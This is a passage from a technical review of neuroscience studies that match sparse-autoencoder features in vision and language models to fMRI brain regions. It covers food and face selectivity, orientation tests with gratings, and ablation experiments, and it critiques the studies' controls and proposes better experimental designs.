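The maps for the word region matched food about as often as words. This seems to support a surprising result from Chen and colleagues, who found that many of the prototypes with the largest weights for the visual word form area were of food. They suggest that pictures of food and strings of letters share dense textures and repeated shapes. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the word region responds to food.

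But food captions matched the body region's maps just as often, so the table is not evidence of a special link between food and words. The scoring may favour food, since there were 14 captions for food and nine for words, and a category needed just one good caption to win. Some of the food matches could also arise because people in COCO photographs are often eating.

BrainSAIL can't correct for correlations that its encoding model learned from whole photographs. If faces and bodies usually appear together, the regression may give weight to both, and both will be bright in the map. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues report that the brain-based maps did not consistently separate faces from bodies, although CLIP's own maps did. They suggest this is likely because faces and bodies appear together in the NSD. The map for the food region also highlighted a pair of sunglasses and a pink dress. Food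 in photographs is often small and brightly coloured, so the encoding model may have learned those properties instead.

### Showing objects without their company

Controlled images can separate an object from its usual surroundings. Food is a good test case because the recent claims of a food region came from NSD photographs of natural scenes. In a follow-up experiment in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, the researchers added grey-scale images of food on scrambled backgrounds to a standard localizer. New participants had food-selective patches next to the FFA, so the researchers ruled out colour and context as the main causes.

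Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, found that the component's preference for food depends on context. They scanned six new people, used 50 NSD photographs to locate the component in each, and then measured its response to other images. The component preferred food in NSD photographs, and responded similarly when they were in grey-scale. The preference was weaker in pictures of tabletops and similar spaces within reach, and they found none for objects cut out on a white background.

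The two results may be compatible. The first experiment searched for any voxels that preferred isolated food, whereas Fang and colleagues fixed the component in advance and tested whether its preference survived. There may also be more than one food area. In *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) found two clusters. Clutter affected responses in the cluster nearer the middle of the brain but not in the outer one. Another explanation is that these areas respond to things people can pick up. In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024) compared the areas that responded more to graspable food than to animals with those that responded more to tools than to animals. In the left lateral cortex, the overlap between the two averaged about 43% of their combined area.

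An SAE feature that matches the food component on NSD photographs might therefore track food, cluttered tables or graspable things. Researchers could test this by running the control images through the vision model. If the feature also stopped preferring food when the food was shown on a white background, it would share an unusual property with the component, and a shared label would not easily explain that match. A feature that detected food on any background would be easier to name but would match the component less well.

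Researchers can run these tests on models without modification. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) ran human localizer images through a network and found 339 units that preferred faces to every other category. The preference was modest, with a $d'$ of 0.36, well below what Dipani and Ratan Murty's criterion requires.

Localizers have their own bias because they include only a few categories. In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024) plotted the responses of a face-selective region to 720 kinds of object in three people. As usual, nine kinds of face image produced a much larger response than nine kinds of object. But across all 720 kinds, the responses declined gradually, with no step between faces and everything else, and the ten kinds that produced the strongest responses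 included animals and body parts. Ritchie and colleagues argue that such regions represent whatever is relevant to a type of behaviour, such as social interaction, and that experiments with few categories make them look more specialised than they are.

If they are right, whether a feature's top images share a theme is the wrong test of its match to a brain region. Chen and colleagues treat mixed themes as a weakness of the SAE, but a feature that responds to faces and animals might track a region with graded responses better than one that responds only to frontal faces. A match between text and the OFA is harder to defend, because word captions matched the face regions' maps for only 5% of photographs in BrainSAIL's test. Comparing the feature's responses with the region's across hundreds of kinds of object would settle such cases better than looking at 20 pictures.

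### Testing features with gratings

Orientation is much easier to control than food. Many neurons in V1 respond most to edges at a particular angle, and physiologists study them with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) applied this method to SAE features in vision transformers. They used 720 gratings, combining 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. They compared their results with published properties of V1 neurons and did not record brain responses themselves.

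For each feature and stripe width, they averaged activity over the patches of the image and combined the four stripe positions. This gave a tuning curve, the feature's response at each orientation $\theta_k$. They subtracted the curve's lowest value to get $\tilde{r}_k$, then computed an orientation selectivity index:

$$\text{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde{r}_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde{r}_k}$$

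Each term in the numerator can be drawn as an arrow whose length is the feature's response and whose direction is twice the grating's angle. The angle is doubled because a grating looks the same after half a turn. The index is 0 if the feature responds equally to all orientations, because the arrows cancel, and 1 if it responds to only one. For each feature, the analysis uses the stripe width that gives the highest index.

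Choosing the best of five widths makes a high index more likely by luck. If an unselective feature had a 5% chance of passing at each width, independently, it would have a 23% chance of passing at one or more. Mohan and colleagues correct for this with a shuffle test that repeats the choice. In each shuffle $b$, they randomly reassign the orientation labels on all five curves, compute the five indices and keep the highest:

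$$\text{OSI}^{(b)}_{\text{null}} = \max_f\, \text{OSI}\big(\pi_b(r(\cdot, f))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the stripe width and $\pi_b$ is the reassignment. A feature counts as selective if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles produce an index at least as high as its real one.

The threshold still lets through 5% of unselective features, or about 102 in a dictionary of 2,048 if none are selective. If 30% of the features pass, about 26% are actually selective, assuming the test detects every selective feature.

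The 5% figure also assumes that responses to neighbouring orientations are unrelated. Gratings five degrees apart look almost the same, so even a random filter tends to have a smooth tuning curve. Shuffling makes the curve jagged, which usually lowers the index, so the random filter may pass as selective.

The index also doesn't depend on how much the response changes. Suppose a feature's activity rises and falls smoothly between 10.00 and 10.01 as the grating turns. Subtracting the lowest value removes the baseline, and the division removes the scale, so the index is 0.5, the same as for a feature that varies between 0 and 1. With five curves of this shape, about 5% of shuffles would reach 0.26, so both features would pass easily. In a real neuron, noise would hide such a small change, but a network's responses have no noise.

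### What the gratings revealed

Mohan and colleagues compared models trained in five ways and found that the training method affected orientation selectivity most. Selective features were generally most common in early layers. MAE had the most in late layers, while AIMv2, a model trained to predict an image piece by piece, lost them earliest. The selective features responded at half strength or more to gratings within 15 to 40 degrees of their preferred angle, a range typical of V1.

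The paper's most useful result comes from a form of RSA on raw activations rather than from the SAEs. It measured how well the similarity between two gratings' activations followed the difference in their angles. This score usually rose and then fell with depth. It stayed high until about 60% of the way through the DINO models, fell within the first 10% of AIMv2's depth, and was still rising in MAE's last layer. In six models, it peaked at or near the best layer from which to start retraining the model for new tasks. It was the best of nine candidate predictors, which included the share of selective features, a measure that, unlike this score, depends on the choice of axes.

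A linear regression could still recover orientation with an $R^2$ above 0.95 in every layer, so a falling RSA score doesn't mean that the information was lost. The score fell because other properties had become more important in determining which images had similar representations.

Each SAE was trained on only 256 photographs, compared with more than a million for some other vision SAEs. The small number matters less for orientation than it would for objects, because each photograph provides hundreds of patches and most patches contain edges. The researchers also rotated the photographs at random so that horizontal and vertical edges would not dominate. But 256 photographs still contain a limited range of textures, and gratings look unlike any of the photographs.

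Some features may not have responded to the gratings at all. The plots use a special marker for layers with fewer than 20 selective units. Among 2,048 active but unselective features, about 100 should pass the selectivity test by chance, so an SAE layer with fewer than 20 probably had many features that did not respond. The share of selective features then depends partly on how many features the gratings activate, which makes models harder to compare.

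The study does not establish whether the SAEs helped. Mohan and colleagues use the model's raw coordinates as a baseline for the SAE features but give no figures for the difference. They compare trained and untrained networks only for individual neurons in one CLIP-type model. In that model, training increased the number of selective neurons in early and middle layers and reduced selectivity in deep layers. The deep layers of the untrained network must therefore have had some selectivity, as the argument about random filters would predict.

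Training SAEs on untrained copies of the same models, with the same 256 photographs, would show how many features pass the shuffle test when the vision model has learned nothing.

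## Language studies with stricter controls

Two 2026 studies of language models fit encoding models to SAE features and used controls that most of the vision studies lack, such as equally large sets of random features and brain-region predictions recorded in advance. Participants listened to speech instead of looking at photographs, but the controls don't depend on language, so researchers could also use them with the NSD.

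### Semantic features against random ones

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, examined which features let a language model predict brain activity. They used public recordings of eight people from *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*. Each person listened to 27 stories, about six hours in all. The main results come from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, where the SAE has 16,384 features for 1,600 activations.

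GPT-4 sorted the features into types based on the passages that activated each one most. About 41% were semantic, responding to words with related meanings. The others tracked grammar, word form or the model's uncertainty about the next word, or had no clear pattern. Guo and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict activity in about 5,000 voxels per person from different sets of features, and scored the predictions on whole stories they had left out of the fit.

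| Predictors | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.310 |
| All SAE features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 |
| Principal components | 0.251 |
| Random features with the same total variance | 0.213 |
| Random projection to 847 dimensions | 0.201 |
| The same number of random features | 0.198 |
| All features except semantic ones | 0.189 |

The count-matched control uses as many random features as there are semantic ones, which addresses the simplest objection, that any 6,700 or so predictors would do as well. The variance-matched control accounts for the ridge penalty, which favours features that vary strongly. The semantic features make up 41% of the dictionary but 52% of its variance, so the researchers added random features until they matched that variance, which took about 55% of the dictionary.

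The comparison with principal components shows that not every compact summary of the layer predicts the brain equally well. The random projection, which mixes the activity into 847 arbitrary combinations, addresses the objection that middle layers may predict the brain best only because they vary along more dimensions than early or late ones. But this control was unlikely to match 0.285. If the layer's 1,600 activations varied equally, a projection to 847 dimensions would keep on average 53% of the variance that the raw activations explain, and the correlation would fall from 0.310 to about 0.23.

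The two random sets also come from the learned dictionary, so they test whether GPT-4's category identifies the useful features. The baselines don't include a random dictionary, so they don't test whether training the SAE produced better features than random directions would have.

The variance-matched score is also surprisingly low. A random 55% of the dictionary should include about 3,700 of the semantic features, yet it scored only 0.213, compared with 0.189 for a model with no semantic features. According to Guo and colleagues, the semantic features overlap so much that they vary like about 1,200 independent ones. A random half of them should therefore have kept much of their predictive power. The paper doesn't explain the low score, so the control needs replication.

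The full SAE predicted brain responses slightly worse than the raw activations did in all eight people, whereas SAE features did better in Longon and colleagues' vision study. The SAE's purpose here is to divide the predictive information into parts that people can name, so the worse prediction doesn't count against it. But the case for the SAE therefore depends on whether the division is right.

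### A map predicted in advance

Guo and colleagues' second test addresses the division directly. They split the semantic features into five groups and used three earlier bodies of neuroscience research to predict which brain regions each group should match. They report completing the table of predictions before examining the SAE results.

| Feature group | Predicted regions |
|---|---|
| Concrete objects and living things | Posterior temporal, angular gyrus |
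| Events | Posterior temporal, inferior frontal |
| Emotions | Anterior temporal, dorsomedial prefrontal |
| Social and mental life | Inferior frontal, anterior temporal |
| Space and location | Angular gyrus, posterior temporal |

The five groups and five regions make 25 combinations, and the table predicts ten of them. The rank correlation between the predictions and the encoding scores was 0.72. The maximum possible was 0.85, because the predictions are yes or no. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of those were among the predicted ten. If the seven had fallen at random, the probability of six or more being among the predicted ten would have been 0.007.

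A good average score could not produce this result, because each group has exactly two predicted regions and a group that predicts every region well gains no advantage. Some regions are easier to predict than others, and the easiest, the posterior temporal cortex, appears three times in the table. If the scores had depended just on each region's overall predictability, the correlation would have been only about 0.23.

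The baselines for this test are less convincing. Random features scored 0.04, but random groups without labels wouldn't be expected to match a map of labelled groups. A fairer control would label random directions in the same way as the SAE features and test the resulting groups. People's ratings of individual words scored 0.31, but they covered only concreteness, emotion and social content, not space or events. Principal components scored 0.38, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers assigned them to groups.

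The predictions also fit one of their sources poorly. In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) mapped brain responses to stories in seven people. Guo and colleagues cite this study for linking spatial content to the angular gyrus and social content to the inferior frontal cortex. But Huth and colleagues found that areas near the angular gyrus preferred social concepts, with areas for numeric, visual and tactile concepts around them. They also left Broca's area, in the inferior frontal cortex, out of their atlas because its responses weren't uniquely semantic. Guo and colleagues required two of their three sources to support each prediction, but they list only one for the prediction linking events to the inferior frontal cortex.

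GPT-4's labels are probably a smaller problem than they seem. When the researchers deliberately changed 20% of the labels, the correlation with the predicted map fell only to 0.58. They also had two graduate students check 500 features, but only for broad types such as semantic and syntactic. The paper reports no such check for the five semantic groups, the ones that matter for the map.

Several figures in the paper are inconsistent. The students disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of features according to the text, but on 21% according to the table of their answers. There are eight significant combinations in the text, all of them predicted, but the test includes only seven. Removing the semantic features reportedly lowered the explained variance by 0.14, but the full model explained only 0.092. These errors are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, though they don't all favour the conclusion,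 since eight correct predictions out of eight would be an even stronger result.

Even if the numbers were correct, the map would be evidence for groups of features, not single ones. The five groups average more than 1,300 features each, and rotating the features within a group would leave the ridge predictions, and therefore the map, unchanged. Eight participants are also few for 25 comparisons, although the scores varied little from person to person.

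### Eighteen features per voxel

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, came closer to testing single features. They used 7-tesla recordings of eight people who each heard 200 varied sentences three times. They averaged Gemma-2-2B's SAE features over the tokens of each sentence and calculated the sentence's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives its words a lower probability.

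For each voxel, the researchers kept the 8,000 most promising features, selected a few of these with the lasso, and refitted the selected features with ridge regression. The refit always included surprisal, a simple predictor, so the score shows what the features add to it. With a Matryoshka SAE, the lasso selected an average of 18 features per voxel.

A selection this narrow is risky with so little data. Each fit used 160 sentences, so the best of about 11,000 unrelated features would correlate with a voxel at roughly 0.3 by chance. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the whole selection inside each round of cross-validation and scored it on sentences that the selection had not used. They also tried to predict each voxel from the features of the wrong sentences, and the features of the correct sentences predicted it better.

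The researchers validated the method on voxels whose preferences they already knew. Earlier work on the same recordings had found two main patterns in responses across the sentences, one for how hard a sentence is to process and one for how abstract it is. The researchers took 20 voxels from each end of each pattern in each person. Surprisal alone predicted the responses of voxels that preferred difficult sentences, and adding the SAE features did not significantly improve the predictions. The features did improve predictions considerably for voxels that preferred abstract or concrete sentences. Among the 160 voxels that preferred abstract sentences, a feature for emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144, and a feature for scenery had a negative weight in 156.

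The researchers chose all 160 voxels because their responses followed the same pattern over the same 200 sentences, and voxels with nearly identical responses will tend to get the same features. This agreement across voxels is therefore closer to one successful test than to 160. The test could still have failed, since the SAE had learned its features without brain data.

The split-half results show how much the choice of features depends on the sentences. When the researchers repeated the analysis on each half of the sentences, 11 of the 15 most common features were the same. For a single abstract voxel, an average of only 24% of the features selected in either half were selected in both. If each selection contained 18 features, about seven would be the same. That is far more than expected by chance, but too few to treat a voxel's list of features as a description of that voxel.

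A comparison with the raw activations is stronger evidence against the idea that SAE features are the right axes. The same procedure selected about as many raw activations as Matryoshka features, and the two sets predicted the voxels about equally well. If voxels matched the SAE's axes more closely than the model's original ones, fewer SAE features than raw activations should have been needed. SAE features have the advantage of being easier to name, but the brain data don't show that they are better axes than the raw activations.

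One of the features selected most often across the language areas also shows how a match can be misleading. The feature is active only on the first token of a sentence, so its average over the tokens depends on how many tokens the sentence has. Every sentence had the same number of words, but the model splits rare words into several tokens. The averaged feature therefore tracks rare words, even though the feature itself responds only to position.

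The best evidence came from voxels that responded reliably but followed neither of the two main patterns. A group of 32 such voxels shared a set of ten features, mostly about people. Lepori and colleagues then looked for voxels with the same tuning among 1,490 others, without using the voxels' locations. In the five people with enough matches, 143 of the 178 matching voxels lay in the left temporoparietal junction, a region associated with thinking about other people's thoughts. The ten features also predicted 86 voxels well but with a different pattern of positive and negative weights, and only 20 of those lay in that region.

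Neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so the 178 successes are not independent. The search also used the same 200 sentences. Using a simple label for whether a sentence mentions people might have led to the same region. Still, the location was not part of the selection, so it is a much better check than looking again at a feature's top sentences.

Lepori and colleagues also found that the first 128 features of the Matryoshka SAE, which capture the most general information, predicted voxels better than all the others combined (more than 30,000). They checked that the later, narrower groups contained similar numbers of features active on at least 50 sentences. Since a voxel pools so many neurons, this result may reflect the coarseness of fMRI as much as the brain's use of broad features. Either way, voxels could provide little evidence about most of the dictionary.

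Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, built a related feature space from "concept atoms", which are sparse, non-negative features learned from word embeddings. The atoms predicted brain responses to stories as well as the original embeddings did, and helped separate overlapping maps of time, space and number. In Lepori and colleagues' comparison, SAE features predicted responses better than these atoms, but had the advantage of using each word's context. In both studies, predictions from the sparse features were easier to interpret than those from the original dense features, but no more accurate.

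### The same designs with photographs

A vision experiment could combine Guo and colleagues' predicted map with Lepori and colleagues' sparse selection, and add a random dictionary, which neither study used. The NSD is much better for selecting features because it has 9,000 photographs instead of 160 sentences, which lowers the highest correlation expected by chance among the features from about 0.3 to about 0.04.

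Researchers would first label the features without using NSD responses. They could run localizer pictures through the vision model and label a feature a face feature only if it activated more strongly for faces than for every other category on two separate sets of pictures. They would use the same rule for body, place and word features, and use gratings to identify orientation features. This method would not require a language model, and the rule would apply equally to raw units and random directions.

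Researchers would then write down which brain regions each group of features should predict best. Face, body, place and word features should each best predict the regions that respond most to that category, and orientation features should best predict V1 to V3. If the labels meant nothing, shuffling them would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching all five groups to the expected regions.

That map alone would be too easy to predict. Any features chosen for preferring faces, including random ones, will tend to predict a face region. The informative prediction is how much better the learned features do than each of several alternatives. For 50 face features, the comparisons would be:

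| Comparison | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|
| 50 random features from the same SAE | The face label adds nothing |
| Random features with the same variance, active on as many photographs | The strength or frequency of the features explains the score |
| 50 face features from a random dictionary | Any directions that pass the face test would do |
| The face-selective raw units | The SAE was unnecessary |
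| Labels for the contents of each photograph | The features add nothing that a person couldn't have listed |

For the last row, researchers could use the concept labels that Wasserman and colleagues produced for the NSD's photographs. A short list of questions might also be enough. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* describes an encoding model built from language models' answers to yes-or-no questions about stories. With 35 questions, it predicted brain responses 13.9% better than a standard set of 985 word features.

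The second part would test single features in the same regions. For each voxel, researchers would use the lasso to select 1, 5 or 20 predictors from each of the learned dictionary, the random dictionary and the raw units, with simple predictors such as Gabor filters always included. They would make each selection once on each half of the training photographs and score it on the shared photographs. They would predict in advance that fewer learned features are needed to reach a given score and that both halves yield mostly the same ones. If 20 raw units did as well as 20 learned features, as Lepori and colleagues' results suggest might happen, the voxel data would give no reason to prefer the SAE's axes.

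At least one prediction should concern something a category label could not supply. For example, researchers could predict that the brain's food component will be matched best by the SAE food features that stop preferring food on a white background, as the component does. Fang and colleagues found this effect in people outside the NSD. Many published maps of these regions rely on the NSD itself, so basing the prediction on them would make the test circular.

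To avoid tailoring their predictions to the results, researchers could make all their choices using data from two of the eight participants, publish the predictions and thresholds, and only then analyse the other six. If learned features were no better than random ones, they would have a 1 in 64 chance of scoring higher in all six people.

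## Whether brain-matched features affect what the model does

Even if learned features score higher than every control in such an experiment, that would not show that the vision model uses them, because brain scores do not depend on the model's later layers. Suppose that, for the four photographs in the earlier example, a layer stores $f$ for faces and $t$ for text, and the later layers report only whether a picture contains text. The feature $f$ has a correlation of 1 with a face voxel, but removing it changes none of the model's answers. If the later layers reported faces instead, the brain score would be the same, but removing $f$ would make the model miss the faces in the portrait and on the magazine cover.

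To remove feature $j$ from a running model, researchers subtract its contribution from the layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$. If $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's direction in the decoder and $g$ is an output of the model, such as its score for "face", then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - z_j\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad g(\mathbf{x}') - g(\mathbf{x}) \approx -z_j\,\nabla g(\mathbf{x})^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j$$

The approximation holds for small changes. The gradient $\nabla g$ measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. A brain comparison uses only $z_j$, but the effect of removing the feature also depends on $\mathbf{d}_j$ and $\nabla g$. If $\mathbf{d}_j$ and $\nabla g$ are at right angles, removing the feature has almost no effect on the output, however well the feature matches a voxel.

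### Present, used and for what

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate three questions that researchers often confuse: whether a system contains some information, whether its later computations use that information, and what role is played by the component that carries it. The first two have different answers even in the brain. Researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

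Removing a component addresses the second question but not the third. If a model recognises fewer faces without a certain feature, the feature may signal faces, or it may suppress a competing answer such as "statue". To tell these apart, researchers would have to predict which other answers should change. If the feature suppresses "statue", the model should start calling faces statues when the feature is removed.

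Removing a feature can also lead to the wrong answer to the second question. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depended on input from the silenced one. Similarly, removing a feature may put a model's later layers in a state that no picture would produce, and the resulting errors need not reflect what the feature normally does.

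The opposite error is to overlook a feature that the model uses. Suppose a layer has two copies of $f$, and the model reports a face whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. The model still recognizes faces after either copy is removed, but not after both are. In language models, later components can also partly compensate for a missing one. So if removing a feature has no effect, that shows only that the model can do without it while everything else is in place.

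### Removing units chosen by a localizer

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether selective units matter to image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scored each unit's selectivity from 0, for the same average activity in every class, to 1, for activity in a single class. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), those results suggested that highly selective units were no more important than others, and perhaps less so. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance and deleting non-selective units lowered it, but that the networks performed best with both kinds.

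Researchers disagree partly because they measure the damage from removing units in different ways. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity predicts its importance for specific classes reasonably well, but not its importance for overall accuracy. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that cut accuracy on one class from 80% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

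The results of removing units also depend on how many are removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work in which removing units one at a time made selectivity look unimportant, while removing several together suggested that it helps. Redundancy between units would explain this difference. The paper also argues that removal cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because the network was trained with them in place. That objection matters for theories of learning, but less here, where the question is what an already trained model uses.

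Removing whole groups of units has produced clearer effects in some vision models. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle removed groups of units, each selective for a different category, from models trained without labels. Removing each group impaired recognition in a different way.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* reports a stronger effect in Topo-Omni, a version of the multimodal model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The researchers arranged its units on an artificial sheet, fine-tuned it so that neighbouring units responded alike, and then used a human localizer to find selective units. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units reduced face identification to almost zero but left recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing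 the units for those other categories barely affected performance on faces. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every input.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found no such specificity in 11 language models and five vision-language models. One localizer compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for reasoning about other minds. The other compared hard and easy arithmetic. Removing the selected units did not do significantly more harm than removing random ones on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the selected ones. Removing the arithmetic units also did more harm on questions about other minds than removing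 the units chosen for that purpose.

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Topo-Omni | Jamaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder | Top 1% of units in the model |
| Intervention | Subtract the face pattern | Set activations to zero |
| Comparison | Units selective for other categories | Random units and the least active units |
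| Task | Identify the category shown | Answer questions about stories, mathematics and images |
| Result | Face identification near zero | No more harm than from random units |

The intervention may explain much of the difference. For Topo-Omni, the researchers computed each unit's average activity on faces minus its average on other categories, then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the unit's activity. If a unit averages 3 on faces and 1 on everything else, subtracting the difference once lowers its activity on a typical face to 1, the level for other pictures, which removes exactly the information the localizer found. Subtracting a larger multiple pushes the activity further, perhaps to levels no picture produces. Setting units to zero is less targeted and can be a large change even for the "least active" units, because activations in these models can be strongly negative.

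The tasks differ just as much. Identifying a face is close to what a face localizer measures, whereas answering a question about a character's beliefs also requires following a story and choosing between written answers. The language localizers were also small, with only 10 stories per condition. At that size, a unit with no real preference has a 1% chance of reaching a $d'$ of about 1.1, so many of the units in the top 1% could be there by chance.

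Topo-Omni's training may also have concentrated information about faces in fewer units. Repeating the suppression in the original Qwen model would test this. Another useful control would be to apply an equally large change to random units in Topo-Omni, because the comparison with other categories shows that the damage is specific to faces, but not that only these units could cause it.

Neither study shows that units matter because they match the brain. In a separate analysis, Topo-Omni's most face-selective units predicted responses in three NSD face regions with noise-corrected correlations of 0.66 to 0.74. But the researchers compared these scores with other models' scores, not with those of less selective units in the same model.

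Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite his study with Dipani as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. The removal experiment described earlier did not test this, because it measured how well the remaining units predicted activity in brain regions. A network could predict activity in the FFA without its face-selective units and still need them to recognise faces.

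### Interventions on SAE features

In the blue jay experiment by Stevens and colleagues, suppressing one SAE feature changed a vision classifier's answer, which is a simple example of a model using a feature. Pach and colleagues' pencil poem is weaker evidence, because it shows that LLaVA responds when someone increases a feature, but not that LLaVA relies on that feature for ordinary pictures.

Some work described as causal concerns what activates a feature, not what the feature does. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features in CLIP to the parts of the image that activated them. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background, but its activity depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. In the layer with the most such cases, about 14% of the features they inspected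 were active away from the part of the image that triggered them.

A test of the method added patches to a blank image in order of their estimated importance to a feature. This restored the feature's activity faster than adding the patches where the feature was most active. The test is good evidence of what a feature tracks, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because later layers might ignore it.

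*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared SAE features with simpler ways to change the output of AION-1, a model that receives telescope images together with a map of where software has detected an object. Moving the map by 25 pixels, without changing the image, typically lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov then tried to restore the estimate by adding a direction to the model's internal activity.

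The simplest candidate vector was the difference between the model's average activity with correct maps and with shifted maps. For the SAEs, Kendiukhov combined the features whose activity differed most between the two conditions. All the added vectors had the same length.

| Direction added | Share of the lost brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13% |
| 15 SAEs | 26% to 75%, median 52% |
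| Difference of means | 64% |
| Principal components | 68% to 73% |

All 15 SAEs did better than the random direction, so their features captured something that affects the output. But 13 did worse than the difference of means, a baseline that takes one subtraction to compute. This baseline has an advantage here because it is computed from the contrast being tested. An SAE would be more useful for finding properties nobody had thought to contrast.

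The random seed had a large effect. Three SAEs, each with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time, restored 54%, 70% and 52%. The second did better than the difference of means and the other two did worse, so a researcher who trained only one SAE could have reached either conclusion about which method was better. The SAE with the best reconstruction restored only 54%.

Kendiukhov's experiment adds directions instead of removing features and involves no brain data, but it is relevant because brain matching similarly selects features by how they respond, not by how they affect the model. The features that respond most clearly to a property may not be the best ones for changing how the model handles it. Random dictionaries would also be a useful control in such experiments, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs sometimes scored nearly as well as trained ones on causal editing.

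### Removing brain-aligned features

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether brain-matched features affect what a model does. It uses three models that accept video, sound and text (Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Ming-flash-omni-2.0) and fMRI responses from four people who watched the sitcom *Friends*.

The researchers trained a TopK SAE on a layer about halfway through each model. They correlated every feature's activity over time with the average response of each of seven large brain networks, which together cover the cortex. For each network, they took the 24 features with the highest correlations. Removing duplicates left 98 features for Qwen3-Omni, 115 for MiniCPM and 111 for Ming.

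For comparison, they chose the same number of features with mid-range brain correlations, matched as closely as possible for how often and how strongly they were active. They then set one group at a time to zero and measured how much this worsened brain prediction and the model's answers on five benchmarks.

In all three models, removing the brain-aligned features reduced the accuracy of brain prediction more than removing the controls did. The extra loss in correlation was 0.010 for Qwen3-Omni, 0.003 for MiniCPM and 0.001 for Ming. This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected the features for how well they followed brain responses to the same series. It confirms that the removal worked but doesn't show whether the models need the features.

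The benchmark results do address that question. On OmniBench, a set of questions that combine images, sound and text, Qwen3-Omni became much less accurate.

| Qwen3-Omni | Accuracy on 571 OmniBench questions |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.3% |
| Control features removed | 60.8% |
| Brain-aligned features removed | 51.7% |

The gap of 9.1 percentage points between the two removals is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 7.3 \times 10^{-7}$), even allowing for tests on three models and five benchmarks. In MiniCPM and Ming, however, the extra loss of benchmark accuracy was close to zero.

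The effect in Qwen3-Omni was also largely confined to one benchmark. Across all five benchmarks, the gap was 1.73 points, or 67 of 3,868 questions, and OmniBench accounts for 52 of those 67. On the other four, removing the brain-aligned features led to only 15 more wrong answers out of 3,297, or about 0.5 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Those four mostly test understanding of sound and music, so perhaps the features carry visual or combined information, though the brain data don't show which.

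A more serious problem is that the control features were less active. Matching failed for features aligned with the visual network and with the control network, a set of brain regions involved in directing attention and behaviour. These features were 1.6 to 7 times as active as their controls. Zhang and colleagues excluded both networks from their main analysis of brain prediction, but the benchmark test used all 98 features. They also matched activity averaged over short stretches of film, but features are removed at individual tokens, where they report that the controls were less active.

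Removing the brain-aligned features therefore changed the model's internal state more. If damage grows with the square of the change, for example, removing twice as much activity does four times the harm, whatever the features represent. A fairer comparison would match the size of the total change at every token,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in S} z_{jt}\,\mathbf{d}_j \Big\rVert$$

where $S$ is the set of removed features and $t$ is the token. Repeating this with many control sets would also show how much the damage varies from one set to another.

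Even if the control features matched the brain-matched features perfectly for activity, the two groups would still differ in how well they track the film. Features that follow brain responses to a film must follow something in it, whereas features with middling correlations may follow little of it. The lists for the seven networks also overlapped heavily, with only 98 different features filling 168 places. Many features were therefore among the best for several networks, as one would expect if they tracked something general, such as whether anyone was speaking. A better control group would track the film's content equally well but match brain responses poorly.

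The evidence for the study's main result, a gain in accuracy from brain-based training, has a similar gap. The researchers added small trainable modules to the models and trained each one first on questions linked to one brain network. These modules usually outperformed random ones, but the random ones had not received that first round of training. The researchers acknowledge that the extra training, rather than the brain's organisation, might explain the advantage.

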